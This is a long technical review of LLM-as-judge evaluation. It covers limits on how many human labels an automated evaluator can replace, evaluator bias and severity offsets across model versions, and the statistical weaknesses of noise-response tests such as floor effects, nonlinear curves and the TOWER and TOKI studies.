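They then considered new models that may be better than the evaluator. If the evaluator's verdicts are correct no more often than the model's outputs are good, ρ² can't exceed 0.5, and the evaluator can at most double the effective number of human labels. Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly and the evaluator judges 90% of those answers correctly. The evaluator then makes as many mistakes as the model, so people have to measure errors that are as common as the failures they wanted to count. With 500 human labels, the team can get at most the precision that 1,000 labels would give without the evaluator.

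Actual savings were often smaller. Dorner and colleagues calculated the limit for several models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, and for GPT-4's verdicts on MT-Bench. With pass-or-fail verdicts, the limit exceeded two only when the best models of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. High agreement doesn't guarantee any saving, since a program that passes every output can agree with people 90% of the time without saving any labels.

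The theorem doesn't apply when judging is much easier than doing the task. In an extension for prediction-powered inference, Dorner and colleagues show that an evaluator that makes a quarter as many mistakes as the model it judges could multiply the value of the labels by up to eight. A strong evaluator checking a cheap model's answers might achieve this gain, but one judging the newest models probably won't.

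Later work has mostly tried to make good use of a modest saving in human labels. Arawjo suggests using an evaluator only if ρ² is at least 0.4, and considers it too poor to use below 0.2. By Dorner and colleagues' formula, evaluators at these two values multiply the effective number of human labels by at most 1.67 and 1.25. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) proposes collecting more human ratings for the types of output where the evaluator's ratings are least informative. This can help, but when Dorner and colleagues tested sampling by type, evaluators of the best models still rarely more than doubled the effective number of labels.

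### When error rates depend on the system

A team can save more labels by measuring an evaluator's error rates on one system and reusing them for another, but correcting with reused rates can be worse than not correcting at all. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had two evaluators judge answers to biology questions from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher. The table gives Gemma's estimated lead in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets.

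| Method | Mistral Large as evaluator | Gemma 4 31B as evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
| Same error rates for both models | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Separate error rates for each model | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) |
| PPI++ | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | +13.7 (+4.2 to +22.4) |

Reusing the error rates made the wrong model look better by an even larger margin, with an interval that excluded the true value. Both evaluators were much worse at judging Gemma's answers than Qwen's. For Mistral Large, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and 0.09 on Gemma's. Using separate error rates for each model avoided this false confidence but gave intervals too wide to use. PPI++ identified the better model but overestimated its lead.

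A team can check for this problem by labelling some outputs from each system and comparing the evaluator's error rates, but this check isn't sufficient. On maths questions, Fiedler found no clear difference in how well the evaluators judged the two models. The models were almost equally accurate, yet reusing the error rates put Gemma 6 to 9 points behind, with intervals that excluded zero.

### Severity offsets and new model versions

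Evaluators that give scores can also be too harsh or too generous. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, measured this in 12 models. The hypotheses and analysis were fixed before the main data were collected, though only the author's own records confirm the timing. Each model scored 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam three times, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. A model's severity offset was its average score minus the average human score.

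The offsets ranged from +30 for Llama 3.3 70B to −189 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, a spread of 219 points. Yet all 12 models had similar correlations with the human scores, between 0.47 and 0.56. Adding the same number to all of a model's scores doesn't change its correlation, so correlation can't reveal these offsets. The human scores came from practice websites that don't identify who graded each essay, so it's debatable whether they are the right zero point, but the spread between models doesn't depend on that choice.

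Sunkavalli also used four sets of English essays, each scored by two trained graders. The two graders' averages differed by about 1% of the scale, while the gap between the highest and lowest model offsets was 15% to 33% of it. Comparing the extremes of 11 models with a single pair of people exaggerates the contrast, but the standard deviation of the models' offsets was still 8 to 15 times the graders'.

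A model's offset on one set of essays was a poor predictor of its offset on another. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the harshest on the English essays, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 was near the middle. From one collection to the other, the models' offsets changed by −0.84 to +0.42 standard deviations of the human scores. The language, the students and the graders all differed, so the cause is uncertain. The rubric probably contributed, because asking for one overall score instead of five separate scores on the same Brazilian essays changed the offsets by −0.79 to +0.41.

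New versions of a model changed the offsets too:

| Change of model | Change in average score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

Sunkavalli predicted that updates would change severity but not agreement with people, yet agreement clearly changed in four of the five cases. All the models ran on Amazon's hosting service, so some of the changes may have come from its software. The effect on users is the same either way, and Norman and colleagues warn that providers sometimes change hosted models without telling anyone. Rescoring a fixed set of 20 essays would have detected four of the five changes at least 86% of the time. Detecting the smallest change would have taken about 100 essays.

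### Averages and single verdicts

If a school switched its essay grader from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6, its students' average score would appear to fall by 133 points even if their writing hadn't changed. Sunkavalli estimated each version's offset from 100 human-scored essays and subtracted it, which reduced the false decline to 0.1 points on average. In 95% of simulated cases, the remaining error was within 13 points.

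The same correction helped individual students much less. Across all models, the typical error on a single essay fell from 191 points to 160. An offset is an average, and a model that is too harsh overall may still be too generous to some essays. With a pass mark of 600, Nova Lite at first wrongly failed 56% of all essays and wrongly passed 1%. After the correction, it wrongly failed 10% and wrongly passed 16%, so about a quarter of students still got the wrong result.

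Correcting a pass rate has the same limitation. In the worked example, the evaluator passed 800 outputs, and the correction shows that about 769 of the 1,000 were good. It can't identify the 69 bad outputs among those that passed, or the 38 good ones among those that failed. A school could use corrected scores to compare its average results from year to year, as long as it remeasured the offset whenever the model, the rubric or the type of essay changed. To decide which students pass, the school would need a more accurate evaluator or a human grader.

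## What a falling score shows as noise grows

Correcting an evaluator's errors takes human labels, and a team may have very few. In March 2026, Khomiakov and Frellsen proposed a way to reject bad evaluators before using them. They add more and more noise to the input and check whether accuracy falls. If it doesn't, they argue, the evaluator is probably ignoring the input or relying on shortcuts, and nobody should trust it. But accuracy could also hold up because the evaluator can still read the noisy input, which would be a reason to trust it more.

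### Noise-response calibration

Khomiakov and Frellsen call their procedure noise-response calibration. The tester chooses a series of noise levels, from mild to strong. The model labels the noisy items five times at each level, and the tester records its accuracy each time, then fits a straight line to all the results:

accuracy = intercept + slope × severity + random error

A one-sided t-test checks whether the slope is below zero. The task counts as sensitive to noise if a true slope of zero would produce a decline at least this steep less than 5% of the time, and as insensitive otherwise.

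For text, severity sets the chance that each word is dropped or misspelled. For tables, the tester adds random noise to the numbers and measures severity in decibels (dB) of signal-to-noise ratio:

standard deviation of the noise = standard deviation of the column × 10^(−ratio/20)

The noise is 1% as large as the column's normal variation at 40 dB, 10% as large at 20 dB, and equally large at 0 dB. Khomiakov and Frellsen tested each table twice, once with separate noise in each column and once with noise that followed the correlations between columns.

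GPT-5-mini received 20 labelled examples in each prompt. As noise grew, its accuracy fell significantly on all four text datasets, where it had to identify the sentiment of reviews or financial news. With tables, accuracy fell on only 49 of 138 classification tasks. R², the share of the variation that the predictions explain, fell on five of the 21 tasks that involved predicting a number.

In all of these tasks, the model predicted a label or number for a review or a row of data. It never judged another system's output, so the results are only indirect evidence about whether it would notice a broken step in a proof. They also come from a single model. Calculating accuracy requires correct labels, so any team that can run this procedure already knows the model's accuracy on clean items, and the slope is useful only if it adds information beyond that.

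### What the table results can support

A table task counted as sensitive if accuracy fell significantly under either kind of noise. With two tests at the 5% level, a task that noise doesn't affect has almost a 10% chance of counting as sensitive. Of the 49 sensitive classification tasks, 32 declined under both kinds of noise, which would rarely happen by chance, and 17 declined under only one. If noise had no effect on the 106 tasks other than those 32, and the two tests were independent, about ten would still have declined significantly under exactly one kind. Many of the 17 may therefore be false positives.

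Some of the published classifications also conflict with the p-values beside them. A regression task about superconductivity is classified as sensitive to both kinds of noise, but both its p-values are about 0.20. Going by the p-values alone, scores declined on six regression tasks under at least one kind of noise, and on only one of those under both.

The insensitive tasks are harder to interpret, because a test can miss a real decline. Under separate noise, the slope was −0.0009 per decibel for both the credit-approval task and the forged-banknote detection task, which would be a loss of nearly 4 percentage points over 40 dB. The p-value was 0.001 for credit approval and 0.087 for banknotes, so the same estimated decline was significant only for credit approval. To show that an evaluator is insensitive, a tester should decide in advance how large a drop would matter, then check that the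 confidence interval for the drop excludes it. If the interval is too wide to exclude it, the result is inconclusive.

Noise was also unlikely to lower accuracy in several tasks. The prompts showed at most ten columns of each table. Of the 48 classification tasks with ten or fewer columns, 23 were sensitive, compared with one of the 17 with more than 50. A model that sees only ten of 60 columns may not have enough information to do the task even when the data are clean. In other tables, the model could still use columns of words or categories, which the noise did not change.

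A model that ignores its input and always gives the most common label will also have a flat curve, but its confusion matrix would show the problem without any noise.

Khomiakov and Frellsen checked whether insensitivity predicts poor results on new, clean data. Median accuracy was 69.1% on 41 sensitive tasks and 61.8% on 83 insensitive ones. The 95% interval for the difference ran from −3.6 to +18.6 points, so there may be no difference. If there is one, insensitivity might be a sign of a bad evaluator, as they suggest, or poor accuracy might cause insensitivity, because a model that is already guessing can't get much worse.

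### Floor effects

When a score can't fall because it is already near its minimum, researchers call this a floor effect. With two equally common labels, guessing gives an accuracy of 50%, so noise that destroys all the information can cost a perfect evaluator only 50 points. With five labels, it can cost 80. Dividing each slope by 1 minus chance accuracy puts them on the same scale:

| Dataset | Labels | Slope | Chance accuracy | Slope as a share of the largest possible loss |
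|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 2 | −0.21 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Yelp reviews | 5 | −0.41 | 0.20 | 0.51 |
| SST-2 film-review sentences | 2 | −0.42 | 0.50 | 0.84 |

Severity runs from 0 to 1, so each slope is the fitted change in accuracy between no noise and full noise. Khomiakov and Frellsen write that Yelp deteriorated most and IMDB least, and suggest that the difference in chance accuracy may be why. But SST-2 has the steepest slope even before the adjustment, and its chance accuracy is the same as IMDB's. Text length more likely explains the gap between SST-2 and IMDB, because a long review usually expresses its opinion several times, while the sentiment of a single sentence may depend on one word.

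This adjustment assumes that the model was perfect on clean text. Dividing by clean accuracy minus chance accuracy would be better, because that is the margin the model had to lose. If the model rated only 65% of clean Yelp reviews correctly, for example, the fitted loss would be 90% of its margin, and Yelp might not be far behind SST-2.

Floor effects can also distort comparisons between groups of items. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence*, Shah (2026) gave two small models a claim and an article about it, and asked whether the article supported the claim, refuted it, gave too little evidence, or gave conflicting evidence. Shah then damaged the articles and concluded that models lost more accuracy in languages with less training data. But Llama 3.1 8B was only 18% accurate with clean Romanian articles, so it could lose at most 18 points. In English,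 it started at 80% and lost 63 points.

Very hard benchmarks have the same problem. *LANTERN* (2026) finds no clear effect of noise on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and attributes this to the questions' complexity. Models that were mostly guessing would also show no clear effect. *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction* (2026) sensibly leaves datasets out of one of its comparisons if every standard method scores at chance, since there is nothing to learn from them.

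### Curves that a straight line misses

The slope also depends on the shape of the curve. Here are five made-up evaluators, with their accuracy at five levels of severity and the change that a fitted line would give from one end to the other:

| Curve | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | Fitted change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0 |
| Threshold | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 50% | −32 points |
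| Linear | 90% | 80% | 70% | 60% | 50% | −40 points |
| Saturating | 90% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | −32 points |
| U-shaped | 90% | 70% | 50% | 70% | 90% | 0 |

The threshold and saturating curves have the same slope, although one evaluator withstands all but the worst noise and the other fails as soon as any noise is added. The U-shaped curve has the same slope as the flat one, so that evaluator would be classed as insensitive under the straight-line test, even though its score had fallen 40 points halfway through the noise range.

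All of these departures from a straight line occur in practice. In *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025) inserted invisible characters after every letter of school maths problems. Qwen3-30B's accuracy fell from 95.6% on clean text to 57.5% with one extra character per letter, 7.0% with two and 2.2% with three. DeepSeek-Reasoner's fell only from 94.4% to 88.5% with one and 70.6% with three. A test that stopped at one extra character would have made DeepSeek-Reasoner look nearly insensitive to the noise.

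Shah's results are closer to a saturating curve. One test altered important details in the sentences most relevant to the claim. Llama's accuracy in English fell from 80% to 22% when 40% of the sentences were altered, and only another 5 points, to 17%, when 70% were. Over 90% of the loss came at the first level, so the experiment can't show how little damage was needed. The kind of damage mattered more than the increase from 40% to 70%. Deleting the most relevant sentences at the 40% level left accuracy at 56%, probably because missing evidence is less harmful than false evidence.

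Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026), in *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, measured curves at 13 noise levels and fitted them with exponential decay, in which each further increase in noise does less harm than the one before:

share of clean quality that remains = A × e^(−*k* × noise rate) + (1 − A)

Here *k* is how fast quality falls, and 1 − A is the share of quality that noise never removes. For nine models that compare the meanings of sentences, A was about 1. When the researchers deleted words at random, *k* was between 1.41 and 1.57, so the models kept about 86% of their quality with a tenth of the words gone. When they replaced characters at random, *k* was between 5.68 and 8.70, so the models kept only 42% to 57% of their quality with a tenth of the characters changed.

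Models read text in chunks called tokens, which are often whole words. Deleting a word removes only its tokens, but one wrong letter can split a word into several unfamiliar pieces. At the same noise rate, replacing characters disturbed the tokens 4 to 10 times as much as deleting words. The damage from a 10% noise rate therefore depends on the kind of noise, so testers can't compare how steeply scores fall across different kinds.

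More noise doesn't always do more harm. In *The Text Uncanny Valley*, Tong, Xu and colleagues (2026) inserted spaces inside words at 11 rates, from none to a space between every pair of adjacent letters. They asked models to find lines missing from or added to a document. Gemini 3.0 Flash, GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Haiku often did worst at moderate rates and then partly recovered. On one set of maths documents, Claude 4.5 Haiku's score for finding added lines fell from about 0.95 to 0.75 and then returned to about its original level. Tong and colleagues suggest that the models read nearly normal text as words and fully spaced text as letters, and that neither method works well on a mixture.

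Adding a few spaces to computer code raised the scores at first, perhaps because the spaces split long names into readable parts. An evaluator that fails a test for steady decline on such data might still be reading the text well, because a higher noise level may not leave it with less usable information.

### Ordered trends and detection rates

Some trend tests use only the order of the noise levels. The Jonckheere–Terpstra test compares each run with every run at a higher severity and counts how often the noisier run scores lower. Unlike a fitted slope, its result doesn't depend on the spacing of the severity scale. Spacing matters for tables because a decibel scale spreads out the mildest noise. If a schedule ran from 40 dB to 0 dB, the noise would be no more than a tenth of each column's normal variation for the first half. Accuracy might barely change until near the end, so a straight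 line would fit badly.

A simpler option is the rank correlation between severity and the drop in score, which is 1 if the drop grows at every step. Hossain, Abdelfattah and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-Judge for Semantic Judging of Powerline Segmentation in UAV Inspection*, define this measure for an evaluator of drone images but report only the average drops. In their experiment, a small program marked the power lines in each photo, and GPT-4o scored the result from 1 to 5. They added artificial weather and lighting effects to the photos before the program ran. The rank correlations below follow from their averages:

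| Effect | Drop, mild | Drop, medium | Drop, severe | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 3.124 | 3.143 | 3.115 | −0.5 |
| Snow | 0.700 | 0.853 | 0.963 | 1 |
| Rain | 0.465 | 0.581 | 0.806 | 1 |
| Sun flare | 0.479 | 0.558 | 0.507 | 0.5 |
| Shadow | 0.631 | 0.581 | 0.562 | −1 |

Fog had by far the largest effect, yet its rank correlation is negative. Even mild fog lowered the score by more than 3 points on a scale where the largest possible drop is 4, and the small differences between fog levels are probably random. Rank correlation gives these differences as much weight as large ones. With only three levels, a random order gives a perfect correlation one time in six. The trend for rain is more convincing because the 95% intervals for mild and severe rain don't overlap.

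The evaluator's scores fell steadily only as rain and snow worsened, although Hossain and colleagues conclude that they do so as conditions worsen in general. They didn't fall steadily with shadow, but that doesn't prove GPT-4o made a mistake. Darker shadows may not have made the program's markings of the power lines any worse, and the paper doesn't report how well the program found the lines at each severity. Testers who damage an output indirectly need to measure its actual quality at every level.

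Ranking individual items is more demanding than ranking averages. In *LLM as a Meta-Judge*, Eigler, Libovický and Hurych (2026) had language models rewrite reference texts at six levels of damage, from a paraphrase to severe invented content. They calculated the rank correlation between damage level and score across all the texts. A scoring method does well on this measure only if its scores for mildly and badly damaged texts overlap little. They limited the levels to six partly because many levels are hard to describe without overlap, and a method shouldn't lose credit for failing to separate equally bad texts.

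Trend tests and correlations still reduce the whole curve to one number, so a team deciding whether to use an evaluator should also look at its detection rate at each severity. Suppose an evaluator flags 10% of clean answers, 15% of answers with a wrong unit, 40% of those with a wrong step and 90% of those with a wrong conclusion. Its paired discrimination is 5, 30 and 80 points for the three errors. With enough items, the downward trend would be highly significant, but the evaluator would be a poor choice for finding wrong steps.

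### Blind or robust?

An evaluator with a flat curve is robust if the damaged input still contains the information it needs and it uses that information. In Zhuo and colleagues' experiment, every original letter was still there, and a model had to work out the numbers in each problem to solve it. Robustness therefore explains DeepSeek-Reasoner's high accuracy much better than blindness does, although the model may have seen some of these well-known problems in training. Accuracy on noisy input also depends on the prompt. With one invisible character per letter, Qwen3-30B without its thinking mode solved 43% of the problems. Telling it to remove the extra characters raised its accuracy to 66%, and giving it a worked example raised its accuracy to 79%.

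The clearest way to test whether an evaluator ignores the text is to remove all the information from it. If the evaluator still identifies the sentiment of reviews after the tester has replaced every word with random letters, its accuracy can't come from the text. It may be picking the most common label or using a clue elsewhere in the prompt. Moderate noise alone can't show this, because nobody knows how much information is left. The tester can instead have people or another model label the same damaged items. If they stay accurate too, it isn't a concern that the evaluator's score doesn't fall.

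Testers can also combine harmless and damaging edits, as MAWILE and *AutoMetrics* (2025) do. If an evaluator's verdict on a review stays the same when typos are added but changes when the reviewer's opinion is reversed, the evaluator is robust to typos. If the verdict stays the same in both cases, the evaluator is failing to detect changes that matter.

Memorisation is a less convincing explanation for flat curves than it seems. *Elephants Never Forget* (2024) showed that language models had memorised many popular tables. *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction* tested for this by changing the prompt so that a model learning only from the examples would never give the original labels. The model still recovered nearly all the original labels for an iris dataset and a breast cancer dataset. But in Khomiakov and Frellsen's results, iris had one of the steepest declines, and one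 of the breast cancer datasets was close behind. GPT-5-mini may not have memorised the same data. If it had, noise could still have lowered its scores by making familiar rows hard to recognise. The steepness of a decline therefore doesn't show whether a model learned the task from its prompt or relied on memory.

An evaluator can also react to noise by becoming less sure of its verdicts without changing them, and accuracy doesn't capture this. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026) tested six models on French text with small errors. At the higher noise level, keyboard typos reduced accuracy by 0.9 to 4.0 percentage points. But the probabilities that the models gave to their answers got worse at each noise level for all six, as measured by the Brier score (the average squared gap between the predicted probabilities and what was true). For Gemma-3-27B, heavy typos reduced accuracy less than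 light ones did, even though its probabilities were worse.

A falling curve isn't always informative either, because nearly every model may respond to noise in the same way. Tao and colleagues measured how noise changed the next-word probabilities of 18 language models. Differences between models accounted for only 0.7% of the variation in the response when they deleted words, compared with 4.6% when they replaced characters. Verdicts might vary more between models than next-word probabilities do, but a test that only deletes words could easily produce the same curve for good and bad evaluators.

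How far a score should fall depends on what the evaluator is judging. Shah had DeepSeek R1 and GPT-4.1 grade the fact-checkers' explanations out of 25. In English, Llama's accuracy dropped by 63 points under the most damaging edits, but the average score DeepSeek gave its explanations fell only from 19 to 15.5. Shah takes this as a sign that automated evaluation underestimates the damage. But the rubric measured how well each explanation used the evidence provided, and three of its five parts were about bias. A fact-checker that reasons carefully from a falsified article will reach the wrong verdict and still deserve a good score.

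Shah's grades support this reading. On 15 English claims, Shah's average score for Llama's explanations fell by 4.4 points, while the average from DeepSeek fell by 3.5 and the average from GPT-4.1 by 4.1. The sample is small and Shah was the only human grader, but the evaluators' scores fell almost as much as those of a person using the same rubric.

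## Whether passing a noise test predicts agreement with people

If evaluators that pass noise tests also agreed with people, a team could skip most of its human labelling. Cho and colleagues gave one evaluator both tests in 2024. Its scores fell as they added some kinds of noise, but its verdicts matched people's labels much less often than always giving the same answer would have. In 2026, Eigler and colleagues ranked a set of scoring methods by their response to damage, and on some tasks the ranking nearly matched the one based on human judgements. Both results can be right, because ranking several evaluators is easier than showing that any one of them gives correct verdicts.

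### TOWER's noise test

Cho and colleagues' evaluator, TOWER, checks whether a text classifier made a prediction for good reasons, without using a language model as a judge. It starts from an explanation, a list of the words that most influenced the prediction, which tools such as LIME and SHAP can produce. TOWER then uses word embeddings to measure how close those words are in meaning to the name of the predicted category. Word embeddings represent each word as a list of numbers so that related words have similar lists.

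Suppose a classifier labels an article "sport". TOWER should rate the prediction as trustworthy if the explanation contains "goal" and "referee", and as untrustworthy if it contains "Tuesday" and "said".

The noise test used the roughly 1,600 classifiers the researchers had trained on clean or damaged data, with four types of noise at five levels. One type, which they call bias, added the irrelevant sentence that a classifier could learn to spot. A second gave examples the wrong label, and a third removed words.

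TOWER's average score fell clearly as bias or label noise increased, but with word removal the slope was close to zero. This doesn't necessarily mean TOWER is flawed, because a classifier trained on sports articles with some words missing can still learn that "referee" goes with sport. Its reasons may be as good as before, in which case a perfect evaluator's average score wouldn't fall either.

### TOWER's human test

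Cho and colleagues then compared TOWER with people on the 328 predictions that remained after their filtering. People had labelled 293 of these trustworthy and 21 untrustworthy, which leaves 14 with neither label.

| People's label | Predictions | Given the same label by TOWER | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy | 293 | about 117 | 0.40 |
| Untrustworthy | 21 | 10 | 0.48 |

When TOWER called a prediction untrustworthy, people agreed only 14% of the time. Overall, it matched people's labels on roughly 40% of the predictions, while a program that always answered "trustworthy" would have matched them on 89%.

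The paper's description of these errors seems to contain a mistake. It lists 60 predictions that TOWER falsely labelled trustworthy, but people called 293 of the 328 predictions trustworthy, so at most 35 of those labels could be false. The number makes sense if the word should be "untrustworthy". TOWER would then have flagged 70 predictions as untrustworthy, 10 of them correctly, which gives the reported 14%. TOWER must also have given many predictions neither verdict, since 117 correct labels and 60 false flags account for only 177 of the 293 trustworthy predictions.

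### Why it passed one test and failed the other

With the slip corrected, TOWER flagged 48% of the untrustworthy predictions and about 20% of the trustworthy ones. The first figure is very uncertain because there were only 21 untrustworthy predictions, but a gap this large would rarely arise by chance. TOWER's verdicts therefore gave a little information about which predictions were trustworthy.

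An evaluator can pass a noise test even if it is often wrong about single predictions. Suppose TOWER had the same error rates on the noisy classifiers. It would flag 20% of predictions from a classifier whose predictions always rested on good reasons, and 48% from one whose predictions never did. Between these extremes, the flag rate would rise linearly with the share of predictions that lacked good reasons. Averaging over hundreds of classifiers would show this trend clearly.

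The same error rates also produce the low precision. If half of the predictions were untrustworthy, 70% of TOWER's flags would be correct. In the human-labelled set, only about one in 16 predictions was untrustworthy, so false flags outnumbered correct ones by six to one.

The program that always answers "trustworthy" is more accurate than TOWER, but it never finds an untrustworthy prediction, and its noise-response curve would be flat. The noise test correctly separates the two, but it can't show that TOWER is good enough to use on single predictions.

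Three features of the study probably widened the gap between the two results. First, Cho and colleagues used the noisy classifiers to choose TOWER's settings. TOWER's success on those classifiers is therefore partly a result of the tuning, and the settings that best detect a planted sentence may not work best on ordinary predictions.

The planted faults also differed from the ones people had to judge. The words of an irrelevant sentence have no connection to the category, whereas a real classifier is more likely to rely on loosely related words. If it labels an article "sport" because of the word "Manchester", people can reasonably disagree about whether that is a good reason.

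Vague category names are another likely cause. If a news category is called "World", words such as "treaty" and "embassy" are good reasons for choosing it but may not be close to the word "world" in meaning. TOWER would then give low scores to many good predictions at every noise level, so the scores could still fall as noise increased.

### TOKI and the 8,000 predictions

Nguyen Tung and colleagues, including Cho, published a successor, TOKI, in 2025. They tested it on about 8,000 predictions that people had judged, more than 20 times as many as were used to test TOWER. The main change was to compare the explanation with a set of keywords for each category instead of relying on the category's name. The keywords for "World" might include "treaty" and "embassy".

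Nguyen Tung and colleagues compared TOKI with a simple baseline that trusts a prediction when the classifier is confident in it. Average accuracy across the datasets was about 0.77 for the baseline and about 0.92 for TOKI. They also tested a version of TOKI without the keywords, which works much like TOWER, and it also did badly. This supports the idea that category names were a large part of TOWER's problem, which the noise test had given no reason to suspect.

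The abstract gives TOKI's advantage as 142% higher accuracy, which can't be right for these averages. An accuracy of 0.92 is about 19% higher than 0.77. An accuracy 142% higher would be 1.86, and the maximum is 1. The averages may also be somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose TOKI's threshold on the same benchmark they used to measure its accuracy. On Cho and colleagues' sample, the program that always answers "trustworthy" came within 3 points of TOKI's average.

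TOKI shows that this kind of evaluator can agree with people, but it provides no evidence that a noise test would have predicted that agreement, because the threshold came from human labels.

### Ranking scoring methods with synthetic damage

The best evidence for a link between noise tests and human judgement comes from Eigler and colleagues, who had language models rewrite reference texts at six levels of damage. They asked whether this synthetic data could replace human judgements for choosing an automatic metric, a formula or small model that scores a text by comparing it with a reference. They tested 28 metrics, four versions each of seven methods. Some methods, such as BLEU, ROUGE and chrF, count shared words or letters. Others, such as COMET and BLEURT, are neural networks trained on human ratings.

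The comparison has three steps:

1. For each metric, calculate the rank correlation between its scores and human judgements of real system outputs.
2. For each metric, calculate the rank correlation between its scores and the damage level of the synthetic texts, with the sign reversed so that a good metric gets a positive number.
3. Calculate the rank correlation between the 28 results of the first step and the 28 results of the second.

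Eigler and colleagues call the final figure the meta-correlation. It is 1 if ranking the metrics by damage and by human judgements gives the same order, and around 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

They did this for question answering, summarisation and translation. The table gives the meta-correlations for each model that wrote the damaged texts from prompts that included examples of the damage levels. CUS-QA contains questions about local knowledge, MOCHA tests reading comprehension and RoSE contains summaries of news articles.

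| Task | Llama 4 Scout | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen 3 30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUS-QA, Czech | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| CUS-QA, Slovak | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| CUS-QA, Ukrainian | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| MOCHA | 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| RoSE | 0.47 | 0.04 | 0.83 |
| Translation, Czech to Ukrainian | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| Translation, English to Hausa | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.33 |
| Translation, Xhosa to Zulu | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.29 |
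| Translation, English to Icelandic | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.37 |
| Translation, English to Czech | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.33 |

Without examples in the prompt, Qwen did even better on the Czech and Slovak questions, at 0.96 for both. These results are impressive, but the four versions of a method usually score similarly, so the evidence is closer to a comparison of seven methods than of 28 independent metrics.

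The weakest result is 0.04, for RoSE with Llama 3.3. Qwen reached 0.83 with the same metrics and human judgements, so the difference came from the damaged texts. A version of chrF that ranked second by human judgement came 15th on Llama's texts, while a version of BLEURT rose from 15th to first. Eigler and colleagues tried five wordings of the damage instructions and found little effect, but they tested them only on the Czech questions, where the method already worked well. A team with a new task cannot know beforehand whether its generator will work as well as Qwen or as poorly as Llama 3.3 did on the summaries, and the researchers accept that a small set of human labels may still be necessary.

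Czech-to-Ukrainian translation has some of the highest figures, which Eigler and colleagues attribute partly to a technical fault. The standard version of ROUGE discards Cyrillic letters, so all four ROUGE metrics failed on Ukrainian and were easy to rank last. But the fault explains only a small part of the result. Without ROUGE, the figures recalculated from the published correlations are 0.91, 0.77 and 0.87 for the three generators.

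Despite the low figures for English-to-Czech translation, a team could have used the noise test to find a good metric. Of the 28 metrics, 22 had correlations with human judgements between 0.20 and 0.26, so their order was close to arbitrary and no test could be expected to reproduce it. The five metrics that agreed best with people were well above the rest. The same five ranked highest on the texts damaged by Llama 3.3 and by Qwen, and four of them took the first four places on Llama 4 Scout's texts.

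### A good ranking can come with the wrong values

Even when the meta-correlation is high, a metric's response to damage may not show how well it agrees with people. Here are four of the metrics on two tasks where the meta-correlation was about 0.9 or higher. "People" is the metric's correlation with human judgements, and "damage" is its correlation with the damage levels in Llama 4 Scout's texts.

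| Metric | Czech questions: people | Czech questions: damage | Czech to Ukrainian: people | Czech to Ukrainian: damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| chrF | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| BLEURT-20 | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| COMET (2020) | 0.53 | 0.15 | 0.37 | 0.63 |
| BLEU, runs of up to four words | 0.34 | −0.05 | 0.15 | 0.39 |

Within each task, the four metrics rank in the same order in both columns. But COMET agreed with people more on the Czech questions than on the translations, while the damage results alone suggest it was nearly useless for the questions and good for the translations. The damage results made all four metrics look worse than they were on the questions and better than they were on the translations.

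The definition of damage helps explain the low values for the questions. At the mildest level, the generator reworded the answer without changing its meaning. At the fourth of the six levels, it replaced one detail with a wrong one, such as a nearby town. As with Dejl and Pearson's clinical notes, a method that counts shared words, such as BLEU, can easily score the wrong town above the correct paraphrase. This probably happens less often with real systems' answers, since a correct answer to a factual question often uses the same words as the reference.

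Ranks don't change when every metric gains or loses the same amount, so these shifts don't lower the meta-correlation. They matter a great deal to a team with only one evaluator, which needs to know whether that evaluator is good enough. Its rank doesn't show this, because every evaluator in the ranking could be poor.

Even an accurate estimate of a metric's correlation with people wouldn't show whether its individual verdicts are right. Turning scores into verdicts requires choosing a threshold, and the threshold doesn't affect the metric's correlation with people or with injected noise. TOWER's average scores, for example, moved in the right direction under two kinds of noise, but most of its verdicts on single predictions were wrong.

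### Do the rankings hold for LLM judges?

None of the 28 metrics was a language model with a prompt and a rubric. The most direct evidence on such evaluators comes from Ludwick and Hsiao. Their own tests ranked 11 models much as human labels did (a correlation of 0.85), but those of the Judge Reliability Harness did not (0.10). Both tools used Claude Opus 5 to write the tests and started from the same 1,200 examples, so the difference probably comes from the edits each tool specified and how it checked them. Noise tests may therefore predict agreement with people for one set of edits but not for another, even with the same evaluators.

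With only eleven evaluators, the rough 95% interval for the higher correlation is wide, from about 0.5 to 0.96. The correlation is therefore good evidence of some link, but not of a close one.

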